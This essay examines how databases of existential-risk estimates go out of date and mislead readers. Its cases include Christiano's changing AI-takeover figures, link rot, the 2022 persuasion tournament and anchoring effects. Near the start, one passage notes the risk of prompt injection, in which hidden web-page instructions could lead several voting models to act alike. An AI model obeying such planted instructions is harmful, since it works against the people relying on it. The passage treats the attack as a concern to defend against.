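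It is also unclear how well models handle corrections. On Grokipedia, a general encyclopedia written by xAI's model, users can suggest edits for the model to review. Writers for Lawfare found that some suggestions, including a simple, well-sourced update about SpaceX's stock market listing, had been waiting for more than six weeks.

*Wikipedia, but written by AIs* proposes that several models vote on one another's changes, with dissenting opinions recorded separately. The author worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for models in a web page. Models that read the same page might all follow those instructions. Voting may also add little when nobody is attacking. Huotala and colleagues found that models mostly made the same screening decisions, and in Zabaleta and Lin's tests, voting raised the F2 score only from 0.786, for the best single model, to 0.808.

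A quicker safeguard is to have the model copy the exact sentence containing each estimate into the row. The curator can then search the source for that sentence and check the number, the event and the time horizon in a minute or two. Caveats are often elsewhere in the source, so someone still has to read beyond the quotation before approving the row.

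## Keeping entries current

An entry that was accurate when a curator approved it can be misleading a year later. The estimator may have changed their mind, someone may have answered the question, or the world may have changed. The link may also have stopped working, or the organisation behind it may have closed.

An old estimate is still an accurate record of what someone thought at the time, but readers may mistake it for that person's present view. In 2003, Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of survival, whatever he thinks now.

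### When estimators change their minds

Paul Christiano's row in Aird's spreadsheet gives an estimate of about 10%, from AI Impacts' August 2019 interview, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He said that failing to align AI (to make it try to do what people want) made the future about 10% worse in expectation. He also said he had made the number up and would give different ones if asked again.

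In November 2026 Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, began a lecture series in Toronto by warning of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later he told the podcaster Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026).

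The figure of 10% therefore turns up in both 2019 and 2026, and someone who compared only the numbers might think his view had stayed the same. His public estimates look like this when each has its own row:

| Date | What he estimated | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Value lost because people fail to align AI | No limit | About 10% |
| December 2021 | The same | No limit | 10% or 20% |
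| April 2023 | AI takeover | No limit | 22% |
| April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly spoils its future | Within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover, with development at full speed | 3 years | About 50% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | Nearer 10% than 1% |

The first two rows give an expected loss, and the others give the probability of an event. An expected loss is the probability of the event multiplied by the share of the future's value it would destroy. If a takeover had a 20% chance and would destroy half of that value, the expected loss would be 10%. In 2019 Christiano thought even an unaligned AI was "probably not that bad", so his probability of ending up with one must have been higher than 10%.

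The 2019 figure also covers only one kind of failure, in which developers try to build an AI that does what they want and get one that isn't even trying to. He left out most other things people worry about. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military.

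He has become more worried. The closest comparison is between 22% for a takeover at any time and about 50% for the next three years alone, although the second figure assumes that nobody slows down. Neither figure belongs in the 2019 row. The right update for that row is the estimate he gave on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, because it, like the 2019 estimate, is of how much worse the future would be in expectation.

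An estimate can change even when the estimator's opinion hasn't. Christiano wrote in 2023 that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything. Stuart Armstrong's 2020 estimate for AI, 5–30%, was well below his 2014 estimate. Aird noted that Armstrong might have grown more optimistic, or that one or both numbers might not reflect a stable belief. A curator can only tell which by asking, and should ask before showing the estimator the old figure, since Christiano admitted that he sometimes anchors on things he has said before.

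Aird believed that Rohin Shah had raised his estimate from about 5% to about 9% during 2020 because he had become more pessimistic about scenarios in which AI abilities jump suddenly. Shah's estimate for a world without additional work by longtermists seems to have risen from about 10% to about 15%, so the apparent benefit of that work grew from five percentage points to six. But Aird put the new figures in the notes and left the old ones in the estimate column, so anyone who sorts or averages the column is still using the 5% figure.

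In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Toby Ord said that the risk from climate change was down and the risk from nuclear war was up, while the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. He gave no new figures because he had rounded the original ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought that none had moved that far. Rounded this way, "1 in 1,000" covers anything from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300, so the nuclear risk could double without changing the entry. Rough numbers need fewer updates than precise ones, but they also hide changes that a funder might care about. A dated note next to the figure, such as "Ord thinks this has risen since 2020", would record the change without inventing a number.

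Even that note could be wrong about climate change. In the forum comments on *The Precipice Revisited*, someone pointed out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now expects serious harm at lower temperatures than it used to. Someone who appears to be Ord replied that this was a serious negative update and that "mixed" might be a better summary. The text on his website still describes climate risk as falling, so a curator who read only that version would miss the correction.

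### When the world changes or someone finds the answer

Ord distinguishes between two reasons for changing an estimate: the risk itself has changed, or we have learned more about it. Both have happened with climate change. Countries' efforts have put emissions on a lower path than they would otherwise have taken, which reduced the risk. Scientists have also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which showed that the worst cases had always been less likely than people feared. It helps to note which kind of change prompted a revision, because only a change in the risk itself leaves the old estimate right for the time it was made.

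Some changes that affect a risk estimate have a known date, so a review can be scheduled in advance. Ord's reasons for thinking that nuclear risk had risen included the war in Ukraine, a collapse in funding for arms-control work, and the approaching end of New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals, which was due to expire in February 2026. A curator who logged his talk could have set the row for review that month instead of waiting for the next annual check. Forecasts with an end date, such as Good Judgment's on nuclear attacks before 2021, also need a review when that date arrives. After that, the forecast can be scored and no longer belongs among the estimates of future risk.

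An entry for an open question goes out of date when someone answers the question, but the curator may not hear about it. For example, the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems posed by Paul Erdős and labels each one open or solved, where "open" means only that he personally knows of no solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems. Bloom replied that the model had found existing papers he hadn't known about.

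The curator used the label honestly, but readers took it to mean that no solution existed. A more exact label would be "no solution known to the curator, last searched in March 2025". The episode also shows that language models are useful for checking such a list, since they can find forgotten papers that a curator has no time to look for.

Models now also answer open research questions. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano cited hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month. A list of open mathematics problems that once stayed reliable for years may now need checking every few weeks. Questions about policy or history probably go out of date more slowly, because nobody can settle them with a proof.

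### When links and hosts fail

A working link can mislead readers if the page it leads to changes. Aird's link for Metaculus's 2019 forecast of human extinction leads to a question whose forecast keeps changing. Denkenberger's figures for nuclear war come from an online model that can also change. A reader who follows either link may find a different number and conclude that Aird made a mistake.

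For one survey on AI, Aird avoided the problem by linking to the Internet Archive's October 2017 copy of the results page. Readers could never check some other sources, such as the Slack channel and private conversation that AI Impacts cites for Peter Wildeford's estimate of 22%.

At least eight of Aird's rows link to the 2008 survey report on the Future of Humanity Institute's website. The institute closed in April 2024, so those links now depend on someone keeping its files online.

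### The upkeep record

MichaelA announced the estimates database in April 2020 and hoped others would help expand and update it. A copy saved in November 2025 gives 1 May 2023 as the date of the last update. He posted the question directory a few days after the database, and a copy of that post saved in July 2026 gives December 2022 as its most recent update. He therefore maintained each of them for about three years, a long time for an unpaid side project, and then moved on to other work.

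Aird tried to hand over both the spreadsheet and the directory. On the spreadsheet's front sheet, he offers to review an improved copy made by anyone else, replace his own version with a link to it, redirect other links there and credit the new curator. For the directory, he offered full editing rights to anyone who wanted to be "in charge" of a Google Doc version. But in March 2022 he moved this offer from the post to a comment below it, along with his other ideas for what the directory could become. By then he had also stopped updating the Google Doc.

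Nobody seems to have accepted either offer. Both depended on a volunteer noticing and coming forward, and the first also required Aird to find time for a review. The front sheet still includes a promise that he will check comments regularly, and CSER's page on the database lists him as its reviewer and curator. A reader could reasonably assume from these statements that someone would have added any important new estimate.

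### Copies that outlive corrections

Even a careful curator can't correct other people's copies. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* draws heavily on Aird's spreadsheet and was last modified in December 2023. One useful column shows whether each estimate is the person's most recent. It has "Yes" for Christiano's 10% from 2019, although he had published several newer estimates by the time the page was last modified, and for Shah's 5%, although Aird had noted that Shah moved to 9%. AI Impacts warns that the page is an incomplete early draft and that "most recent" means the most recent it knows of. The column would be safer to rely on if it gave the date when someone last checked for a newer estimate.

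Copying can also change what a number means. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) lists Christiano at 10–20% in a comparison that starts from the risk of human extinction. The range matches his 2021 answer, which was about lost value. If it came from that answer, the post copied the number without its definition. Christiano published the 22% and 46% estimates a month after the post.

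The worst errors came from software. A search engine for forecasts imported Aird's rows and needed a single probability for each, so it used the midpoint of any range. In one version of its data file, Christiano's 10% became 1%. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, had given a range of 0.1–1%, which became 5.5% instead of 0.55%. Together, these mistakes made Garfinkel look more worried than Christiano. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had guessed 33–50%, which became a probability of 4,150% that the catastrophe happens and −4,050% that it doesn't.

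The file kept Aird's original wording beside each number, so a careful reader could have spotted the errors, but a program that used only the numbers could not. An automatic check that every probability lies between 0 and 1 would have caught the error in Tallinn's row but not the other two, because 1% and 5.5% are both within that range.

Old copies of the spreadsheet also survive. One is stamped 20 May 2020, when Aird was still leaving out Ord's business-as-usual estimate. He later added a row for it, at about 33%, quoting an interview in which Ord says his best guess is "about one in three". Someone using the May 2020 copy would think Ord had never given such a number.

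### How quickly entries go out of date

A simple model can show how much work a database needs. Suppose that half of its entries go out of date every H years, as half the atoms in a radioactive sample decay in each half-life. If nobody repairs anything, the share still current after t years is:

2^(−t/H)

If a curator repairs every entry as soon as it goes out of date, a database with N entries needs this many repairs a year:

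N × ln 2 / H ≈ 0.69N/H

Aird's spreadsheet has gone about 3.6 years since its last recorded update. For a database of 200 entries, the model gives:

| Half-life | Repairs needed a year | Still current after 3.6 years without repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 139 | 8% |
| 2.2 years | 63 | 32% |
| 3 years | 46 | 44% |
| 5.5 years | 25 | 64% |

The last column is generous to the spreadsheet because it assumes that every entry was current in May 2023.

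The 5.5-year half-life comes from a study of systematic reviews in medicine. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania and colleagues, 2007) followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures until new evidence was important enough to justify an update. The median review lasted 5.5 years, and 23% were out of date within two years. A half-life of 5.5 years predicts 22%, so the model fits well at that point. It fits less well at the start, because seven reviews were already out of date when they were published and the model predicts none. In fields where researchers publish a lot, reviews last just under three years, according to a figure cited in *Systematic online living evidence summaries*.

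These values depend heavily on what counts as out of date. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results*, a study of reviews on pregnancy and childbirth, cites earlier findings that only 3–9% of updates to reviews by Cochrane, an international network that reviews health research, change the results and conclusions. If updates are nearly five years apart and 9% of them change a conclusion, the half-life of a conclusion is about 35 years. A curator should therefore expect most checks to leave an entry's conclusion unchanged.

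Medical reviews are also only a rough guide to risk estimates, which can go out of date because one person has reconsidered. The AI section of the May 2020 copy offers a more direct test, but it has estimates from only six individuals, not counting surveys and joint reports. By December 2023, four of them (Shah, Christiano, Armstrong and Buck Shlegeris) had given different figures, while Ord and James Fodor apparently had not. If a third of the entries remained current after three and a half years, the half-life is about 2.2 years. That figure is too low in that some of the four were answering a different question the second time, but too high if people changed their minds without saying so publicly, as they may have.

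A single half-life is probably wrong for a whole database, because some entries go out of date faster than others. Asteroids are not becoming more dangerous, and the 2008 survey's participants can't revise their joint median. Suppose 50 of the 200 entries are about AI and have a half-life of 2.2 years, while the other 150 have one of 20 years. The database then needs about 21 repairs a year, three-quarters of them to AI entries. A curator with little time should check the AI entries several times a year and the asteroid entries less often.

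### What upkeep costs

At half an hour each, 25 repairs take about 13 hours a year and 139 take about 70. Checking all 200 entries once a year to find those that need repair takes another 17 hours, at five minutes each. At $50 an hour, the work would cost about $1,500 to $4,300 a year. Annual checks would keep an average of 94% of entries current with a half-life of 5.5 years, but only 72% with a half-life of one year.

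These sums are small for a foundation, so the databases probably stopped mainly because maintaining them was nobody's job. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) concluded that a policy of regular updates is not enough by itself. Cochrane's policy was to update its reviews every two years, but *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* found that 64.3% of 8,477 reviews had never been updated. For the rest, the median gap between updates was 57.2 months. Li and colleagues also pointed out that some reviews had no important new evidence to add.

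Roughly four to eleven days of work a year is too little to hire someone for, but an institute could add it to an existing employee's duties. The agreement should name a second person who already has editing rights and takes over if the first one leaves. Naming someone in advance takes almost no effort, and Aird's open offers show how hard it is to find a successor after the curator has lost interest. The institute itself could also close, so someone outside it should hold a full copy.

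Review dates also require only one more column. The date should show when someone last checked the entry, even if they changed nothing. With a single "last updated" date for the whole sheet, readers can't tell whether the curator checked Christiano's row that day or only corrected a typo elsewhere. Revised estimates should go in new rows that link to the old ones, so readers can see how someone's estimate has changed and an average can use only the latest figure for each measure.

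Saving each source to the Internet Archive takes about a minute per link, or a little over three hours for 200 links. This works poorly for video, so for an interview like Armstrong's the curator should also write down his exact words and their timestamp.

Version history lets people see what changed and cite the version they used. A Google spreadsheet keeps this history automatically, but people with view-only access can't open the history. The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which classifies descriptions of AI risks from published documents, solves this with numbered and dated releases. The first release, in August 2024, had 777 risks from 43 documents, and by April 2025 the repository had more than 1,600 from 65. Its leader, Peter Slattery, had commented under Aird's question directory in January 2022 that he was thinking about how to build on the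 directory and develop a database.

Someone who cites a numbered release gives readers a fixed text to check. But corrections wait for the next release, and papers go on citing the 777 entries in the first one. MIT's team also has an easier job than Aird had, because its entries report what a document contained, which stays the same after publication. The repository goes out of date mainly by missing new documents. A database of personal estimates could also use numbered releases, but someone would need to go back to the estimators to check whether their estimates had changed.

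A curator who has no time to maintain a database and can't find a successor can still put a notice at the top with the date work stopped and a request not to treat the entries as current. This takes five minutes, but the notice has to go on every page that describes the collection. CSER left it off the home page of its bibliography, TERRA.

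## Disputed estimates and their effect on readers

Readers may learn little about a risk even from an entry with the right number, source and date, because well-informed people disagree enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives the extreme estimates for AI. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks it is effectively zero.

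### A tournament that didn't end in agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to test whether people with such different estimates would move closer if they had to explain their reasons to one another. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters had shown their accuracy on questions that resolve within about two years. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in writing in teams that mixed the two groups, and could revise them. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

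"Extinction" included a fall in world population to below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years. These are the final medians for 2100, alongside answers from a separate survey of college graduates:

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | College graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2% |
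| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 10% |

The experts' median estimate of the risk of a nuclear catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', but their median for extinction from nuclear weapons was more than seven times as high. The institute suggests that the groups disagreed less about the chance of war than about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests.

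Even the ranking of risks is disputed. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Ord, who was estimating existential catastrophe, put engineered pandemics at 30 times the risk of nuclear war. Both ranked AI above the other two.

Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the institute, reports that participants disagreed about extinction from AI nearly as much at the end of their discussions as at the beginning. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a psychological explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. People who carefully weighed each new argument should have changed their forecasts, but people may instead look for evidence that supports what they already believe, especially when no result will soon embarrass them. The participants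 most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The tournament's format may also help explain why months of written argument didn't produce agreement. In comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time they had forgotten the details. Teammates were about a dozen mostly anonymous users. Another participant doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated questions and had wanted to set up calls. A better format might therefore produce agreement.

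The medians also hide most of the disagreement. Among 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate for extinction from AI was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates ranging from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Readers could miss this spread because the published 95% confidence intervals are narrow, with upper limits only two to five times the lower ones. Those intervals describe uncertainty about each group's median, so a curator who listed one as the group's range would make its members look close to unanimous.

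### Nuclear war and the number of deaths

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045, a hundred years after Hiroshima. The experts' median estimate was 5%, the superforecasters' was 1%, and a sample of the US public gave 10%. The median expert or superforecaster spent nine hours on the project's two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words.

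The superforecasters' 1% seems inconsistent with the tournament's results. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050, which at today's population would mean more than 800 million deaths. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so a war that kills at least 10 million must be at least as likely over the same period. Yet the 2022 forecast works out at 0.063% a year, and the 2024 forecast, for the much smaller disaster, at about 0.05%. The two panels may have held different views. Forecasters may also respond more to the idea of a nuclear catastrophe than to the number of deaths in the question. If so, careful wording won't make their answers fully comparable.

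The two groups were closer on what proportion of the risk policy could remove. Williams and colleagues described six policies, and the median expert thought that carrying out all of them would halve the risk, while the median superforecaster thought it would cut the risk by 42%. Since the experts put the risk at 5% and the superforecasters at 1%, those cuts amount to 2.5 and about 0.4 percentage points respectively.

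This matters to a funder. One of the policies was a secure network that would let the leaders of nuclear-armed states talk during a crisis. Participants also estimated how much $500 million of funding would raise the chance that it gets built:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the network without the funding | 15% | 10% |
| Chance with $500 million | 25% | 18% |
| Cut in risk if it exists | 25% | 15% |
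| Risk of catastrophe by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Expected deaths prevented | 12,500 | 1,200 |
| Cost per death prevented | $40,000 | about $417,000 |

The figures in the last two rows are rough because they come from multiplying the medians and assuming 10 million deaths per catastrophe, the minimum in the definition. Most of the tenfold difference in cost comes from the fivefold disagreement about the overall risk. A funder who can pay up to $100,000 per life saved would support the network if they used the experts' estimates but not if they used the superforecasters'.

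### Checking the forecasters' record

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be settled, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Their records so far give little basis for choosing between the groups.

Superforecasters were less accurate than experts about AI progress but more accurate about climate technology. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. Both groups expected too much of climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would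 capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters couldn't beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the rule. This supports pooling answers to a single question, at least in the short run.

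Participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had no meaningful correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so a curator can't use these results to give more weight to the worried or the unworried. The short-run questions may also be poor tests of the dispute, because the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators.

The superforecasters' errors are still a reason to be wary of their 0.38% estimate for AI. They finished forecasting in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and badly underestimated the progress that followed. This doesn't mean the experts' 3% is right, since fast progress makes powerful AI more likely to arrive soon but isn't evidence that it would kill everyone. The next large group of questions will be settled in 2030.

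### Who gets into a database

A database of risk estimates can be skewed even if every entry is accurate, because people who worry about a risk are more likely to estimate it than sceptics, who often decline to give a number. Suppose ten people have thought about a risk, four put it at 10%, and the other six consider it negligible and publish nothing. The average in the database would be 10%, although the average across all ten people is about 4%.

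Surveys can have the same problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event, asked before the discussion, gave a median probability of 40–60% for extinction or severe disempowerment by AI. The organisers had adapted the question from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5%. Besides surveying people who had chosen to attend, they had added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space. AI had also advanced in the two years between the surveys. A database row that reads "AI, 50%, survey, 2026" would be correct but would not show readers these differences.

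Estimates can be disputed even when they come from experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 specialists in AI risk, because generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to compare 24 kinds of risk. It warns that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than those who don't, and that specialists may be less calibrated than practised forecasters.

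In the 2025 survey on P(doom), the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. This may be because learning about the subject makes people worry, or because worried people go and learn about it. A curator who accepts estimates only from people who have studied the arguments will therefore get more pessimistic numbers, but can't tell whether they are more accurate.

The tournament may have had a selection bias too. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One forum commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. This is a guess, since nobody measured participants' personalities.

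Information cascades are harder to spot. The tournament gave participants background material that included earlier expert estimates where these existed. Its medians are a new source, but they are partly a reaction to those estimates. If a curator lists them below the older estimates, readers may think the newer group reached a similar figure independently.

Caveats also disappear as people repeat a claim, a process known as hedge drift. For example, an estimator says "very roughly 10%, and I might say something else tomorrow", a blogger writes "about 10%", and a reader remembers 10%. MichaelA later wrote that he should have discussed this in his announcement, because the database draws more attention to the numbers than to their exact wording and context. The layout encourages hedge drift because the number has its own column, while any caveat is in the notes column with everything else.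 Anyone who sorts or copies the estimates leaves out the caveat.

### Whether anchors cancel out

No one seems to have directly tested Aird's hope that many different anchors would roughly cancel out. A researcher could easily do so by showing some people no estimates, others only Ord's, and others the full list, then asking everyone for their own estimates.

A simple calculation suggests that it is too optimistic to hope that showing readers more estimates will reduce anchoring. Suppose a reader thinks the total existential risk this century is 1%, and that seeing other estimates moves them a fifth of the way towards the average of those estimates. Seeing only Ord's 17% would move them to 4.2%. The eight converted estimates in Aird's May 2020 spreadsheet average 18.2%, so seeing them all would move the reader to 4.4%. Adding estimates helps only if some are too high and others too low by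 similar amounts, which is probably not the case in a collection that over-represents people worried about existential risk.

The list may still help by making readers less confident in any single figure, since those eight estimates run from about 1% to 51%. Aird also compared the database with the realistic alternative, in which people quote one source as if it were definitive, and a lopsided list is probably better than that.

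In the tournament's survey, 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when asked for a percentage. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. The median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

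The examples ranged from a coin flip to the 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes a US president. The answers ended up near the presidential example rather than in the middle, perhaps because people thought extinction belonged with the least likely things on the list. However, the institute had changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Forum commenters disagreed about this, and one proposed repeating the survey with common examples for the odds and rare ones for the percentages.

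It is also unclear how far the result applies to experts. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts, because most already had considered views, and among superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. A commenter replied that even a much smaller effect could be enormous. If the change of format lowered experts' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their 3% estimate for AI would become 0.003%.

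Morris describes a more general problem, which is that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. Asking people to estimate a risk therefore changes their estimate. The institute planned to test other methods, such as asking whether a risk is higher or lower than the risk of being struck by lightning.

### Whether to collect the numbers at all

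Some critics conclude that nobody should base decisions on these estimates. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions, which are also speculative, though it accepts that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk it may be too late. Even Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), who run forecasting tournaments, warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, before the 2022 tournament, that the format suits existential risk badly because feedback is slow and early signs of long-run outcomes are hard to find.

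Defenders of numerical estimates usually reply that verbal ones are easier to misread. Williams and colleagues recall that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the Bay of Pigs invasion's chance of success at 30%, but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean the odds were good. In a 2018 survey, readers' interpretations of "a real possibility" ranged from 20% to 80%.

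There is also evidence that precise numbers carry information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), a draft study of forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament, found that rounding the forecasts into broad ranges similar to verbal categories made them less accurate. The Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* uses what seems to be the same research to defend the project's percentages for mass atrocities, which are also rare.

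This defence of numbers works well for events whose outcomes are soon known, but it is weaker for extinction by 2100, because nobody can check whether 0.4% was more accurate than 1%. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird suggested that uncertainty about the order of magnitude may remain appropriate even after a great deal of research. He also noticed that the possible error isn't symmetrical. Ord's 10% for AI could be too high by a factor of 100 or more, but it can't be too low by that much, since no probability exceeds 100%.

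A second objection is that numbers draw attention away from other kinds of evidence. Aird's slides, *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, list this among the ways a database might do harm. The tournament's participants wrote more than five million words of argument and discussion, but most people are likely to remember only the figures 6% and 1%. Someone who wants to reduce the risk of nuclear war will learn more from the discussion of nuclear winter than from either figure. Linking each number to the reasoning behind it helps only readers who follow the link.

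Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that a narrow community defines the risks. On this view, collecting more estimates from the same people only makes their assumptions look more solid. About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, which gives the objection some support. But the 2024 study recruited specialists in nuclear weapons and still found a fivefold gap between experts and superforecasters, so ties to effective altruism probably don't explain the whole difference. That study had very few participants from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Wider recruitment would answer part of the objection, but it wouldn't be enough if the list of questions left out the risks that the new participants care about.

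James Fodor's 2020 critique of Ord's book shows how a critic can dispute an estimate in detail without trusting numbers. It sets out the conditions that would have to hold for an engineered pandemic to cause extinction, and readers can challenge any of them. A sufficiently deadly pathogen would have to be possible, someone would have to be able to make it, and a group would have to want to release it and succeed. Public health measures and medicine would then both have to fail. If about 7,000 survivors are enough to continue the species, the pandemic would also have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity, directly or indirectly.

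Fodor put the risk from AI at 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's 10%. He offered the figure to show how strongly he disagreed, while denying that sensible estimates are possible. In a spreadsheet, it looks like any other estimate. Leaving it out would make the collection more one-sided, but listing it without his denial would credit Fodor with a confidence he rejected. The best solution is to put the denial in the same cell as the number, so that anyone who copies the cell copies both.

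### Showing disagreement to readers

A curator can reduce anchoring by asking visitors for their own estimates before showing anyone else's. Aird's blank spreadsheet did this, but readers could easily skip it. A web page could hide the numbers until the visitor enters a guess or chooses to go on without one. Aird also suggested that people who share their estimates say which earlier ones they had seen and whether they had them in mind. A curator could then compare the estimates of people who had seen earlier ones with those of people who had not.

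The form used to collect estimates will affect the answers. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared a blank space for a percentage with visual scales from 0% to 100%. People using the scales gave fewer answers of exactly 0%, 50% or 100%, especially if they were less comfortable with numbers. But an ordinary scale is too coarse to show 0.001%, so a form about extinction would need a scale on which each step is ten times smaller than the last. This scale could also push answers up or down, so the database should state which form each person used.

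For display, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends giving the same number in more than one format. Below 1%, frequencies such as "5 in 10,000" may be easier to understand than decimals. It advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X, because some readers see that 700 is larger than 500 and think that 1 in 700 is the greater risk. A common denominator avoids this. The tournament's forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 could look like this:

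| Who answered | Median | Per 100,000 | What readers should know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 AI experts | 3% | 3,000 | Most answers ran from about 0.1% to near certainty |
| 88 superforecasters | 0.38% | 380 | Some answered zero; the group underestimated AI progress up to 2025 |
| College graduates, asked for a percentage | 2% | 2,000 | No examples of unlikely events |
| College graduates, asked for odds | 1 in 30 million | 0.003 | Saw ten examples first |

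Separate rows for each group are better than a combined figure, because an overall median would mostly reflect how many people the organisers recruited from each group. The heading should include the date of the forecasts, October 2022. The table should have space below it for the views of people who reject the question, such as critics who think these probabilities are too unreliable for policy. Objections to a particular number should appear beside it, so that people see them before quoting it.

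CSER asks people who use the databases not to repeat estimates as facts, and to consider the purpose and possible harm of a new estimate before making one. It also recommends stating as precisely as possible what an estimate covers. CSER warns about sensational coverage, but not because it doubts that ordinary people can understand the figures.

A writer can make an estimate harder to sensationalise by reporting the disagreement in the same sentence as the number. "Experts say there is a 3% chance that AI will wipe out humanity" is easy to misuse. A better version is "In 2022, a group of AI experts gave a median of 3% and a group of skilled forecasters gave 0.38%, after months of debate", because anyone who wants to quote only the 3% has to cut the sentence.

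## Whether the databases change what people work on

Someone can read an estimate, believe it, and still not change what they work on. That is often reasonable, because a choice between causes depends on how much the work would reduce each risk as well as on how large the risk is.

### When an estimate changes a choice

If two catastrophes would be equally bad, the benefit of a unit of effort is roughly:

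benefit = probability of the catastrophe × fraction of the risk that the effort removes

Suppose $10 million of work would remove 0.1% of the risk from AI. If that risk is 10%, the money lowers it by 0.01 percentage points. If the risk from engineered pandemics is 3%, the same money does more good there only if it removes more than 0.33% of that risk. For any budget, pandemic work does more good only if the fraction of risk it removes is more than about 3.3 times (10 ÷ 3) the fraction AI work would remove.

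The 10% and 3% are Ord's estimates. He gave the second as 1 in 30, so the unrounded threshold is 3. Other sources lead to different thresholds:

| Source | AI | Engineered pandemics | Pandemic work wins if its fraction is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | 5% | 2% | 2.5 |
| Ord | 10% | 3% | 3.3 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 38 |

The last row uses figures from *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth*, a forum post about the 2022 forecasting tournament. The choice of row affects a donor's decision only if they think pandemic work removes between 2.5 and 38 times as large a fraction of its risk as AI work does. Below that range every row favours AI work, and above it every row favours pandemic work. At 10 times, for example, Ord's figures favour pandemic work and the superforecasters' favour AI work.

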